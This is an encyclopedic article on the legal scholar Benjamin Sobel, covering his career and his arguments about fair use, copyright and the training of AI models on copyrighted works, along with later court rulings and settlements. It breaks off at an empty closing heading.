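# Benjamin L. W. Sobel: career and writings on copyright, privacy and machine learning

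## Who is Benjamin Sobel, and how did he come to write about machine learning and copyright?

Benjamin L. W. Sobel is a legal scholar and an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin Law School, where he works on copyright, privacy and the law of new technologies. His best-known work is "Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis", which the *Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts* published in 2017. The article concerns machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from many examples (its training data) instead of following rules written by a programmer. Those examples are often copyrighted books, photographs or songs, and developers often copy them without permission. Sobel asked whether American law excuses this copying about five years before ChatGPT made the question widely discussed.

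The University of Wisconsin Law School's *Inquiry* (2025), a faculty brochure, calls the article "canonical" to debates about generative AI. The school is Sobel's employer, so its praise is not independent, but citations to the article give the description some support. Sobel's curriculum vitae (2025) lists works that cite it, including the 2024 *Economic Report of the President*, a copyright treatise and two briefs to the Supreme Court in *Google v. Oracle*, a case about copyright in software. As of August 2025, the list included no court opinions. The one judicial citation he reports, from a federal court in Ohio, is to a later article on web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Sobel (2019) also attached the whole 2017 article to *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, his comments on AI policy to the US Patent and Trademark Office.

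### From literature to technology law

Sobel came to the subject from the arts. In the University of Wisconsin Law School's *Fresh Scholars, Bold Ideas* (2025), a magazine profile of three new professors, he recalls that his Harvard College placement test called for an essay on an excerpt from *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*, a 2008 book by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. At the time he was absorbed in music and literature, and he saw new technology changing how people made and circulated both. He saw technology law as the field where people fought over who controls creative work and who profits from it. In his second year he asked Zittrain for a job as a research assistant and got it, and he now says he owes his career to that.

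Sobel's degree was in literature, with computer science as a secondary field. In the spring of 2015 he was a teaching assistant at Harvard Law School for a course called "Anatomy of a Copyright Case". Henry Gutman, who taught it, had argued for the software company Lotus before the Supreme Court, and Sobel drew on the course to write a 27-page teaching case under Zittrain's supervision. *Lotus v. Borland* (Sobel, 2015) follows Lotus's suit against its rival Borland, whose spreadsheet program used the same menu commands as Lotus's. The district court found infringement, but the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the menus were essential to the program's method of operation, and copyright does not cover methods (Harvard Law School, *The Future of Digital Intellectual Property*, 2015). The Supreme Court then split four to four, so the First Circuit's ruling stood without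 becoming a national precedent.

Sobel also used government papers released during Elena Kagan's Supreme Court confirmation to show how the Clinton administration had divided over the case. The White House favoured Borland, while the Copyright Office and the Commerce Department favoured Lotus, and the government never took an official side. The dispute was about where to draw the line between what an author owns in a work and what anyone may take from it, a question that recurs in his later work.

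A second teaching case from that year, *Algorithmic Allegories (version 1.0)* (Comiter, Sobel and Zittrain, 2015), deals directly with algorithms. It starts from an experiment that Facebook ran with researchers at Cornell and published in June 2014. Without asking or telling its users, Facebook changed the mix of emotional content in the news feeds of a random subset of them, left a control group alone, and found changes of mood in what people went on to post. The teaching case sets out the law on commercial practices and on human research subjects, then has students debate six invented situations involving algorithms in print media, charity, business and other fields. Each student then applies the position they took on one of these situations to the Facebook study. Harvard Law School's *New Mega-Hit Case Study on Tech Ethics* (2015) credits Zittrain with leading the project and reports more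 than 100 downloads in the first month.

By February 2015 Sobel had written an unpublished manuscript on computer-generated art and the idea of the author in copyright law. His 2017 article cites it for an assumption he finds among copyright lawyers, that an author's personality leaves a unique trace in a work and that this trace deserves protection. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1903 that personality shows itself even in handwriting. By 2016 researchers had built a machine learning model that could imitate a person's handwriting from samples, and Sobel thought such results undermined the assumption.

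In the summer of 2015 he was a Google Policy Fellow at the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown's law school, and that year he published two newspaper pieces on surveillance. In 2016 he joined CopyrightX, an online copyright law course hosted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. CopyrightX's *Ben Sobel* (2016) describes him as the course's head teaching fellow for 2017 and a fellow of the center, with interests in intellectual property, privacy and cybersecurity. He stayed on as an affiliate of the center until 2021.

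### Copyright and fair use before AI training

Copyright gives an author control over the expression in a work: the particular words, images or notes. It gives no control over the facts or ideas that the work conveys. A historian can stop others from reprinting her account of a battle, but she cannot stop them from repeating the date. Anyone who copies protected expression without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. In the United States the most prominent exception is fair use, which section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out. A judge weighs four factors:

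1. what the copying is for, and what kind of use it makes of the work;
2. what sort of work it is, for instance a novel or a book of reference;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. In 1990 Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York, proposed judging the first by whether a use is transformative, which he defined as being productive and employing the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Repackaging a work fails this test, but using it as raw material for new information, a new aesthetic or a new understanding passes. The Supreme Court adopted the test in 1994 and added that the more transformative a use is, the less the other factors count against it.

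Computers made the doctrine harder to apply, because a search engine must copy whole works to function. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a games company to copy Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. In 2003 and 2007 it allowed image search engines to copy photographs and show them as thumbnails, reasoning that people used the thumbnails to find pictures rather than to enjoy them. The legal scholars Matthew Sag and James Grimmelmann saw a pattern in such rulings, now called non-expressive use, in which a work is copied to extract facts about it rather than to use its author's expression.

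The leading example is *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit, the appeals court that sits in New York, decided in 2015. Leval, by then a member of that court, wrote the opinion. Google had worked with major libraries to scan more than twenty million books, some under copyright, and had built a search engine on the scans. A user who enters a word sees which books contain it and how many times it occurs in each. For many books, Google also shows "snippets", a few sentences around the word. Leval held that copying the books whole was still fair use because the service gives the public information about them and shows too little of their text to replace them.

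He accepted that Google might cost authors some sales. A reader looking for one historical fact may find it in a snippet and never buy the book. But copyright does not protect the fact itself, so a sale lost this way did not count under the fourth factor.

Sobel noticed a tension in Leval's reasoning. Leval had also counted it in Google's favour that the company shows no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines may be all the reader wants. If authors have no claim to sales they lose through the spread of facts, it is hard to see why Google's restraint should matter. To show that the question matters commercially, Sobel cited Yummly, a startup that collected the unprotected parts of online recipes and was valued at $100 million in 2015. He also observed that this narrow view of an author's market owed much of its standing to Leval. The Second Circuit had reversed Leval when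 he tried to apply it in an earlier case about J. D. Salinger's letters.

### From AI authors to AI readers

Much of the legal writing on AI and copyright before 2017 was about whether a computer could be an author, and who would own what it made. Sobel thought the question interesting but old. The Supreme Court had considered in 1884 whether a photograph could have an author, and appeals courts had considered the same question about video game screens in the 1980s. It also wasn't pressing, because, as Grimmelmann had pointed out, nobody had yet produced a work with a plausible claim to a computer author. Sobel looked at an earlier stage, when a program takes in the great many works by people that it needs before it can write or compose.

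In the article's acknowledgements, Sobel thanks Zittrain and William Fisher, also of Harvard, for their mentorship and Grimmelmann for detailed comments, along with the staff and fellows of Berkman Klein and its programme on the ethics and governance of AI. Grimmelmann had helped to develop the idea of non-expressive use, and the article argues that some machine learning falls outside it. Sobel presented drafts in 2017 at a colloquium on internet law in Geneva and at the CopyrightX Summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He did not yet have a law degree, and was still studying for one when he wrote to the patent office in December 2019.

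He gave his plainest account of the argument in an August 2017 interview with the news site Intellectual Property Watch, *The Dilemma Of Fair Use And Expressive Machine Learning* (De Geyter, 2017). He said the most pressing question concerned AI readers rather than AI authors: when does a machine's consumption of works become expressive enough, or commercially important enough, to need permission? He considered facial recognition clearly non-expressive. A system may train on many copyrighted photographs, but it uses them only to match identities with the shapes of faces, which no photographer created. By contrast, he said, Google had recently fed thousands of romance novels to a program to make it write more conversationally. That program learned from the way the novelists wrote, which is much closer to what copyright protects.

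Sobel also argued that he could not download an infringing copy of an album just because listening to it would make him a better songwriter, and he found it strange to allow a machine to do what the law forbids a person to do. This comparison works best against training on pirated copies. Someone who buys the album may learn from it freely, and a developer who buys books could claim the same freedom, though training, unlike listening, involves making further copies.

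Sobel expected fair use to cover academic research and some artistic projects, but doubted that it would protect companies that train commercial systems on authors' expression. He thought a ruling either way in the commercial cases would do harm, and called this the fair use dilemma. He also thought it would be easier to determine whether a machine had copied a work than whether a person had, because a developer could keep a full catalogue of what a system trained on. Nobody can list every song a composer has heard, so courts rely on rough proxies to decide whether she copied one of them. He left open who should be liable if a program wrote an infringing novel without human oversight.

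### Law school, clerkships and teaching

Sobel earned his law degree (J.D.) at Harvard, where he won prizes in intellectual property and private law. He spent the summer of 2019 at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the summer of 2020 in the San Francisco office of the Federal Trade Commission, and he worked at the law firm Durie Tangri in June 2021. He then sought what he calls practical immersion by clerking for judges. He clerked on the First Circuit for Michael Boudin in 2021 and David Barron in 2021–22, and on the Second Circuit for Leval in 2022–23. Boudin had written a concurring opinion in the Lotus case, according to Quimbee's *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International*. Sobel had published his reading of Leval's opinions five years before he joined Leval's chambers.

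In the spring of 2022 he was also a lecturer at Harvard Law School, where he taught a reading group called "Property in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". From the autumn of 2023 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative in New York and was affiliated with New York University's Information Law Institute, working alongside computer scientists and philosophers as well as lawyers. By then copyright was only one of his subjects, and his Copyright Society biography from this period lists privacy and dignitary torts (civil wrongs against a person's dignity or standing, such as defamation) before intellectual property among his interests.

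He moved to Wisconsin in June 2025. The University of Wisconsin Law School's *UW Law Faculty and Staff Updates* (2025) lists him among three new tenure-track professors who work on technology and AI, and he taught copyright and property law in his first academic year. According to his faculty page, the University of Wisconsin Law School's *Benjamin Sobel*, he studies how law and technology "construct legal significance out of raw information". Explaining this to the school's magazine, he said that it is no longer safe to assume that an image that looks like a photograph is one, or that a person reasoned through a lucid piece of text word by word, and that such changes affect how the law treats both.

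Grimmelmann is now his co-author. The two worked with David Stein of Vanderbilt on "Generative Misinterpretation", a paper about using language models to interpret law. They posted it in June 2025, and Sobel presented it to a university business consortium that December. He also still speaks about his earlier subject. In June 2026 the University of Wisconsin Law School's *Submit Your News* (2026) listed an appearance on Wisconsin Public Radio, where he discussed AI, copyright and regulation.

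## Why did Sobel say in 2017 that fair use could not settle AI training, and what have courts decided since?

In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, Sobel (2017) argued that fair use gives courts only two answers about training AI on copyrighted works, both bad. If training infringes, damages could wreck a useful technology. If it is fair use, companies may take the value of authors' writing without paying and sell products that replace them. To pose this dilemma, he first had to show that existing law might not protect training, since many people assumed it did.

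Sobel's argument concerns what he called expressive machine learning, which trains on the expressive aspects of works for an expressive purpose. He admitted that the term is hard to define and left its exact limits to the courts. Earlier rulings on search engines and Google Books had assumed that a machine processing a work does not consume its expression, and that any sales the author loses result from the spread of facts, which nobody owns. Sobel thought that programs that learn to write or compose put both premises in doubt.

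### Where training may infringe

The clearest infringement comes at the start, when engineers copy works into a dataset. Sobel supposed that some engineers knew little about copyright, some counted on fair use and others hoped nobody would catch them. They can avoid infringement by using works whose copyright has expired, buying licences, or relying on the terms under which people post material to a platform. In 2017 Google had also just introduced federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays on users' devices and only small updates go back to the company.

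During training, the software copies the data again, perhaps thousands of times. Sobel thought these intermediate copies mattered little. Many last only moments, and a court that excused the first copy would excuse them too. If a court did not excuse the first copy, the later ones would not increase statutory damages (sums fixed by law, which an owner can claim without proving a loss), because these are awarded per work, not per copy.

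The model itself may also be a copy. In 2016 a master's student, Terence Broad, trained a model to reproduce every frame of the film *Blade Runner* as closely as possible. The result resembled a rough bootleg, with no sound and busier scenes reduced to coloured blobs, but some shots were recognisable. Warner Brothers had the video taken down, then allowed it back after press coverage. Sobel argued that a model that always reproduces its input is as much a copy as a videotape is. He thought a model could also become a copy by accident if it was overfitted, meaning it had learned the quirks of particular examples instead of the patterns they share. A developer who trained on lawfully bought works would still run this risk.

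Finally, a model's output may be substantially similar to somebody's work. Sobel imagined a model trained on every funk recording except James Brown's. All funk owes something to Brown, so the model might produce a song very similar to one of his, although the training records would show that it had never had access to his songs. Sobel set such questions aside to focus on inputs, partly because AI-made works were then novelties that competed with hardly anyone, which is no longer true.

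### Faces and novels

Copying works to train AI is not necessarily infringement, because fair use may excuse it. Sobel compared two datasets, one of which was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test for face recognition. It contains pictures of 5,749 people, taken from photographs that Yahoo News ran in 2002 and 2003. Its makers cropped each picture tightly around the face and reduced its resolution, which removed most of what the photographer had contributed. Training on the cropped pictures does not affect the market for news photographs, and Sobel thought this use might not even need a fair use defence.

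The romance novels that Google had used came from BookCorpus, an ebook collection popular in academic research that included unauthorised copies of copyrighted works. Google had first trained Smart Reply, a feature that suggests answers to emails, on 238 million messages. In a May 2016 paper, a Google team described training a program on BookCorpus to produce sentences that could make the feature more conversational. Google did not notify, credit or pay the novelists, and many of the files carried a standard notice licensing them for "personal enjoyment only". A Google spokesman said the use was fair because the company's purpose was very different from the authors'. He also said the novels were useful because they repeat the same ideas in varied language. Sobel thought this second explanation defeated the fair use defence, because it showed that Google wanted the authors' expression.

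Daniel Schönberger, a lawyer who headed Google's legal work in Switzerland and Austria but wrote in a personal capacity, disagreed. He argued that the research analysed only the building blocks and patterns of human language, which belong to everyone, and that the program's sentences contained none of the novels' expression. Sobel gave three answers. First, Google's own paper reported that the model captured the style and topic of sentences, which are more than building blocks. Second, copyright can protect patterns, such as the sequence of events and the interplay of characters in a play. Third, someone who copies a novel without permission in order to read it presumably infringes, even if nothing she later writes resembles it.

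The first answer is weaker than it looks because copyright does not protect a style or a topic as such, so a model could learn both without taking anything an author owns. The third is stronger because it does not depend on the model's output. It requires only that the copying served to extract value from the author's expression, and the spokesman's explanation supports Sobel on that point.

### The teacher who copies to learn

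Expressive uses such as parody can still be fair, so Google could have argued that its copying was productive because it led to something new and useful. Sobel answered this argument with a footnote from *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 case in which the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes and watch them later. In it, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a teacher who copies to prepare lecture notes is productive, but so is one who copies simply to understand his subject better. If productivity were enough, almost any copying to learn would be fair use.

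Sobel concluded that the teacher must pay for what he reads, even if he goes on to write scholarship. He applied the same reasoning to machines, as in his comparison with the songwriter's album. The footnote does not fully support this conclusion. Stevens was explaining why home taping could be fair although it produced nothing, so his examples show that whether a use is productive does not settle whether it is fair. Sobel himself inferred that the teacher must pay, though this matches how most people get their books.

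### Lost licences and lost livelihoods

Sobel identified two kinds of market harm under the fourth fair use factor. One is the loss of licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to copy them. The court counted harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

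Sobel said such a market existed for training data and that people took part in it every day. Facebook, Google and Amazon gave users free services under terms that granted the companies broad licences over what those users posted. In its failed settlement with authors over Google Books, Google had also tried to license uses of the scans that would never display their text to the public. The terms of service are weak evidence of a market for novels, because people accept them to get an email account rather than to sell their writing. The argument is also circular, because a copier owes a fee only if the copying needed permission, which is the question before the court.

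The other harm is the replacement of authors. Jukedeck, a company, used AI to compose music to order. Customers chose a genre, mood, tempo and length, and paid less than they would to license an ordinary recording. The company did not fully disclose its training data, but Sobel noted that it offered genres such as synthpop, which were so recent that any examples were probably still under copyright. Courts assess what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and Sobel had no doubt that, on that test, machines would take over part of the market for compositions. Unlike a pirated album, such a system competes with the composer for all her future work and need not replace any particular song.

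### The fair use dilemma

Sobel wrote that a blanket ruling against training would have disastrous results, chiefly because of statutory damages. An owner who registered a work before the infringement can claim at least $750 for it, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. According to a *Guardian* headline, Google had used 11,000 novels. If all of them qualified, damages would total between $8.25 million and $1.65 billion. The true figure would probably be far lower, because authors had registered only some of the books. But Sobel called BookCorpus, the dataset containing the novels, "triflingly small" for Google, and other datasets held hundreds of thousands or millions of works.

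He feared that one such judgment would deter everyone else. Research might move abroad, and the only serious developers left would be the largest companies, which could afford licences or already held their users' data. Some systems might train on whatever was free and inherit its biases.

Sobel also considered the opposite outcome, asking readers to imagine a precedent in early 2018 that declared all expressive machine learning fair use. Little would change at first. He thought that after some years, income would have moved from writers and musicians to the owners of the machines, and the people displaced might have no safety net. The law would also favour machine readers over human ones, since a company could process millions of texts without paying while an ordinary reader had to pay for each.

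The second outcome troubled him because a generous reading of fair use would now move wealth from the public to large companies. From the video recorder to file sharing, lawyers had argued about "Big Content, Little Users", meaning studios and record labels and the individuals who copied their products. Fair use let critics, teachers and parodists take a little from the powerful. On the internet of 2017, he wrote, "a few Big Users" were making money from "lots and lots of Little Content", the posts, pictures and videos of ordinary people who owned the copyright in them.

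### What he proposed instead

Sobel's main suggestion was a levy. When digital audio tape arrived in the late 1980s, record companies threatened to sue the makers of machines that could copy music perfectly. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act, which charged a levy on digital recorders and blank media, paid the proceeds into two funds for the music industry, and barred infringement suits over the devices. The law soon failed because its definitions were too narrow, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that they didn't cover an MP3 player. Sobel still liked the bargain behind it and suggested a similar one, in which AI companies would pay a levy and Congress would protect them from lawsuits. He thought the companies might accept because they risked something worse under existing law.

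He did not work out a rate. Dividing the money would be harder than it was for music, since a dataset holds works by far more people, each of whom has lost very little. The proceeds might instead go to arts charities, public programmes for people trying to earn a living from creative work, or a general safety net. He also suggested that a judge could treat a model as a derivative of its training data and award the authors part of the profits without letting them shut the model down. Courts have divided profits between rival owners before, although Judge Learned Hand called the problem "insoluble".

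Sobel admitted that none of this would affect a company that trains on data its users have licensed to it. Google needed no further permission to make Smart Reply write like Gmail users, though it might need permission to make it write like the novelist David Foster Wallace. He also did not think that looser copyright law would do much to reduce bias in AI systems, because companies keep the best data secret whatever the law allows.

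### The California rulings and the Anthropic settlement

Two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first rulings on the training of large language models in June 2025. Neither opinion appears on the list of citations to his work that Sobel compiled that August, so there is no sign that the judges drew on his work where they agree with him.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but he did not excuse it for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Alsup rejected both of the market harms Sobel had described. He held that authors have no right to a market in licences for training, and he likened their fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more writers. The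 ruling on piracy, however, fits Sobel's view that a wish to learn does not excuse taking an illegal copy.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. He too found the training highly transformative, and he ruled for Meta against the thirteen authors who had sued. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The authors lost largely because they had offered no real evidence of this. Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, since no pupil can produce competing books as fast as a machine. Meta had argued that its models learn only statistics about word order and grammar, much as Schönberger had argued for Google. Chhabria answered that people express ideas through word order and word choice. Like Alsup, he rejected the argument about lost licence fees,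 which he called circular.

Together, the two opinions support Sobel's claim that language models learn from expression, but reject his claim that this makes the use hard to excuse under the first factor. They leave his argument about lost licences as his weakest and his argument about the replacement of authors as his strongest. Chhabria also dismissed the first half of the dilemma, that losing in court would stop the technology. He thought this ridiculous because companies that expected to earn billions from the technology would find a way to pay.

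Anthropic then settled the claims over its pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *The Rio Times* ("Where US Courts Stand on AI Training", November 2026). It covered nearly half a million books at about $3,000 each, four times the statutory minimum. Sobel had been right that damages awarded per work could add up to enormous sums. But the payment did not cripple Anthropic, and it did not set a price for training because it compensated authors for the pirated copies.

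### Should a machine learn on the same terms as a person?

Scholars remain divided over the comparison on which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. The law professor Edward Lee begins his case for fair use with universities, where researchers discovered that larger and more varied datasets produced better systems. He argues that developing a new technology is itself a transformative purpose, and that if academics may copy for that purpose, courts cannot say that companies doing the same thing have no legitimate purpose. This argument challenges the distinction Sobel drew between academic research and commercial systems. Lee accepts that commercial motive and market harm still count, and that a model that reproduces passages from its training data may infringe.

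In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, Brauneis (2025) starts with how copyright treats human learners, as Sobel had in the same journal. People have no blanket exemption for copying works to educate themselves, and they pay directly or indirectly for most of what they learn from, so he sees no reason to exempt AI developers. Some argue that training is non-expressive because a machine feels no pleasure in what it reads. Brauneis disagrees, because copyright protects a work's value to people who want to learn from it as well as its power to entertain. He responds to the objection that reading has never required permission by arguing that the law left reading free on the assumption that human memory is limited.

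Brauneis makes the stronger case against a blanket exemption, but his argument does not establish that any particular developer must lose. The outcome of a particular case may depend on dilution, the theory of market harm that Chhabria favoured. The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a pre-publication report in May 2025 but conceded that it was "uncharted territory". Lee thinks it is unconstitutional because copyright gives authors rights in their own writings but does not protect them from new works that copy nothing. Sobel's discussion of Jukedeck was an early version of the theory and is open to the same objection. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026.

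### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, issued a ruling that Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions to which its editors add headnotes, short summaries of each point of law. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and ROSS obtained the material through another company, LegalEase, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. ROSS's system answered users' questions by finding relevant opinions, without writing any text itself.

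The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first thought a jury should decide the case. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use. He found that the second and third factors favoured ROSS, but that the fourth, which he considered the most important, favoured Thomson Reuters. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that he held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train anything itself. Sobel drew this theory of lost licences from *Texaco*, and the California judges rejected it four months after Bibas accepted it.

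On appeal in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Writing for the court, she held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also held that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

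The result confirms Sobel's point that training a machine is not automatically exempt, but it weakens two of his other points. ROSS's search engine, which led people to public court opinions, looks closer to Google Books than to a program that writes novels. Under Sobel's distinction between expressive and non-expressive uses, ROSS should have had a better defence than Google had for BookCorpus. It lost because it competed with the copyright owner, which suggests that competition may count for more than whether a use is expressive. The parties also don't fit his picture of Big Users and Little Content, since the copyright owner was a large publisher and the user was a small company that closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

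Interest groups reacted to the decision in opposite ways. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, took it as a warning to the companies that make chatbots and image generators. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use and said the court had misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the decision's reasoning almost at once in pending suits.

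## How did Sobel's views on copyright and AI develop after 2017?

Sobel's view of the problem has changed little since 2017, but his proposed solution has changed considerably. He still holds that some training takes value from authors' expression, and that the law should not let machines learn on easier terms than people. In 2019 he wanted rules that would help AI companies pay for the works they used. By the end of 2023 he wanted copyright law to restrict those companies so strictly that they would have to campaign to reform it.

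### Market-encroaching uses

In October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public whether existing law dealt adequately with AI developers who copy large volumes of copyrighted material. Sobel, then a law student, replied that it did, except for uses he called market-encroaching, which take in copyrighted expression for a purpose that endangers its market. He contrasted these with non-expressive uses, which he considered clearly fair.

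Sobel gave plagiarism detection as an example of non-expressive use. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a company to copy student papers for a plagiarism detector, partly because comparing texts has nothing to do with their creative qualities. If such a tool exposes an author as a plagiarist, her sales may collapse, but copyright doesn't protect her from losses caused by a fact about her book. His example of market-encroaching use was again programs that learn from songs to compose cheaper ones. He noted that the Chinese company ByteDance had just bought Jukedeck, the music startup he had discussed in 2017.

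"Expressive machine learning" had described what a program learns from and what it is for. Sobel's new term, "market-encroaching use", adds the damage to the copyright owner, and so connects the first fair use factor to the fourth. The Supreme Court moved in a similar direction in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that this licensing served much the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, so the first factor favoured her even if Warhol had given the image a new meaning. Sobel discussed the case that November in "A Protean Test", an essay for the magazine *The Drift*. The decision helps his distinction because it makes competition with the original relevant to the first factor as well as the fourth.

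But using the term also means assuming that copyright should count competition from songs that copy nothing as a harm, which critics of the dilution theory deny. Sobel's two groups also did not cover every case. For example, a researcher might train a model to write sonnets and never release it. That use would be expressive but would threaten nobody's market.

### The European and Japanese exceptions

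The patent office also asked what the United States could learn from abroad. A 2019 European Union directive required member states to create copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. One exception covers research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Another covers everyone else, but copyright owners can opt out of it. Sobel thought this opt-out was too broad because it might let owners block even non-expressive uses, which copyright should not control. He also thought it was too narrow because it made owners choose between withholding a work and letting companies use it for free.

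The complaint about narrowness is overstated. An owner who has opted out can still sell a licence, and her power to withhold the work gives her leverage. Sobel argued more persuasively that negotiating these licences one by one is too expensive, since a dataset may contain countless works whose individual value is hard to assess.

Japan amended its copyright statute in 2018 to allow computer processing of a work where the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or emotion it expresses. Sobel, relying on a newsletter by two Japanese lawyers, read this as a clearer statement of the rule on non-expressive use, and thought the amendment would not excuse market-encroaching uses. He praised both laws for telling developers what they could safely do. Neither law helped companies to pay for training data, however, and he urged American policymakers to look for ways to encourage authorised, paid uses.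 In February 2020 he also sent comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that was holding a public discussion of AI.

### Too many copyrights

In *A Taxonomy of Training Data*, a book chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2021, Sobel (2020) blamed the legal uncertainty around AI on two older features of copyright, whereas lawyers and lawmakers usually blamed the lack of a suitable exception. Copyright arises without formalities such as registration, and it requires very little originality. A holiday snapshot or a restaurant review can qualify as soon as somebody makes it. Anyone who gathers training data from the web therefore copies a vast number of copyrighted works, many by people who never hoped to sell anything.

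Facial recognition illustrates the "mismatched rights, remedies, and rationales" in the chapter's subtitle. People object to the technology mainly because of surveillance, but the person pictured usually has no copyright claim. The copyright usually belongs to the photographer, who loses no sales when a company measures the faces in a photograph. Statutory damages depend on how many works the company copied, which has little to do with how much harm the surveillance does. In his 2019 comments, Sobel had made clear that he did not oppose regulating facial recognition, only using copyright to do it.

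In the chapter, Sobel contrasted market-encroaching uses with "non-market-encroaching" ones, a wider group than non-expressive uses that includes the researcher's unreleased sonnets. He also took a more favorable view of the European opt-out. He now saw it as a formality presented as an exception, because owners must act to keep their work out of a dataset. Most people won't bother, so developers can use their snapshots freely, while a novelist who cares can keep control. The opt-out thus addresses a cause of the problem that another exception would leave in place.

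But it works only if the owner's signal has legal force. In the United States, website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring such files, under the law against breaking digital locks. The court dismissed that claim because the files are "merely requests".

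In the chapter, as in 2019, Sobel wanted the law to be clear that non-market-encroaching uses do not infringe, and he wanted to make it easier for companies to pay for the others.

### Copyright accelerationism

In December 2023 Sobel posted a very different proposal, "Copyright Accelerationism". He made the same argument to general readers in *The Economist* in February 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025 in *AI Disrupting Law*, a symposium issue of the Chicago-Kent Law Review. In political theory, accelerationism is the idea that the way out of a bad system is to push its contradictions until it breaks.

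The argument starts from how the law treats people. Christopher Buccafusco's review of the essay for the law journal Jotwell quotes a new version of Sobel's comparison with the songwriter's album, in which a court laughs at a defendant who torrented the Beatles to learn to write like Lennon and McCartney. AI companies make a similar argument about their models, and many copyright scholars support them. Sobel thinks these scholars are acting from a habit formed while resisting Disney and the record companies, and he calls them decelerationists because they try to slow copyright's expansion. He predicts that a victory for AI companies would help nobody else, because judges would excuse copying by machines but leave in place rulings such as *Texaco*, which went against the oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles.

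Sobel therefore wants scholars to insist on every harsh feature of copyright, including its long duration and low threshold of originality, and to refuse any exemption made only for AI. When the investor Marc Andreessen warned that copyright liability would upset a decade of investment in AI, Sobel replied, "Sounds like you might've made a bad bet." He argues that if the companies want to save that bet, they can use their influence to reform copyright for human readers too. He says he is neutral about AI itself and wants people to be as free to learn by reading as by using a machine. According to Digital Watch's *AI industry's copyright 'fair use' doctrine and the call for equitable reforms*, he argued in *The Economist* that fifty years of copyright protection had restricted access to culture for the benefit of a small group of rights holders.

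Sobel's picture of human learning is too bleak. People borrow books from libraries and read the open web without paying, and section 107 lists teaching, scholarship and research among the purposes that may be fair. Courts can also treat machines and people alike without enforcing copyright strictly against both. Judge Alsup came close to doing so when he ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones.

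Sobel's prediction about narrow victories has held up better so far. The 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta do not help a student who downloads a textbook. Over a longer period, though, courts do apply fair use rulings to new kinds of use. The transformative use test reached the Supreme Court in a case about a rap parody, and appeals courts later applied it to search engines. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, relied on this tendency in a brief in the consolidated suits against OpenAI. Kang quotes its statement that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The group feared that a strict rule made for AI would later bind authors who build on earlier works. If that is right, a generous rule made for AI could also come to protect people, which weakens Sobel's case for opposing one.

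### Would strict enforcement bring reform?

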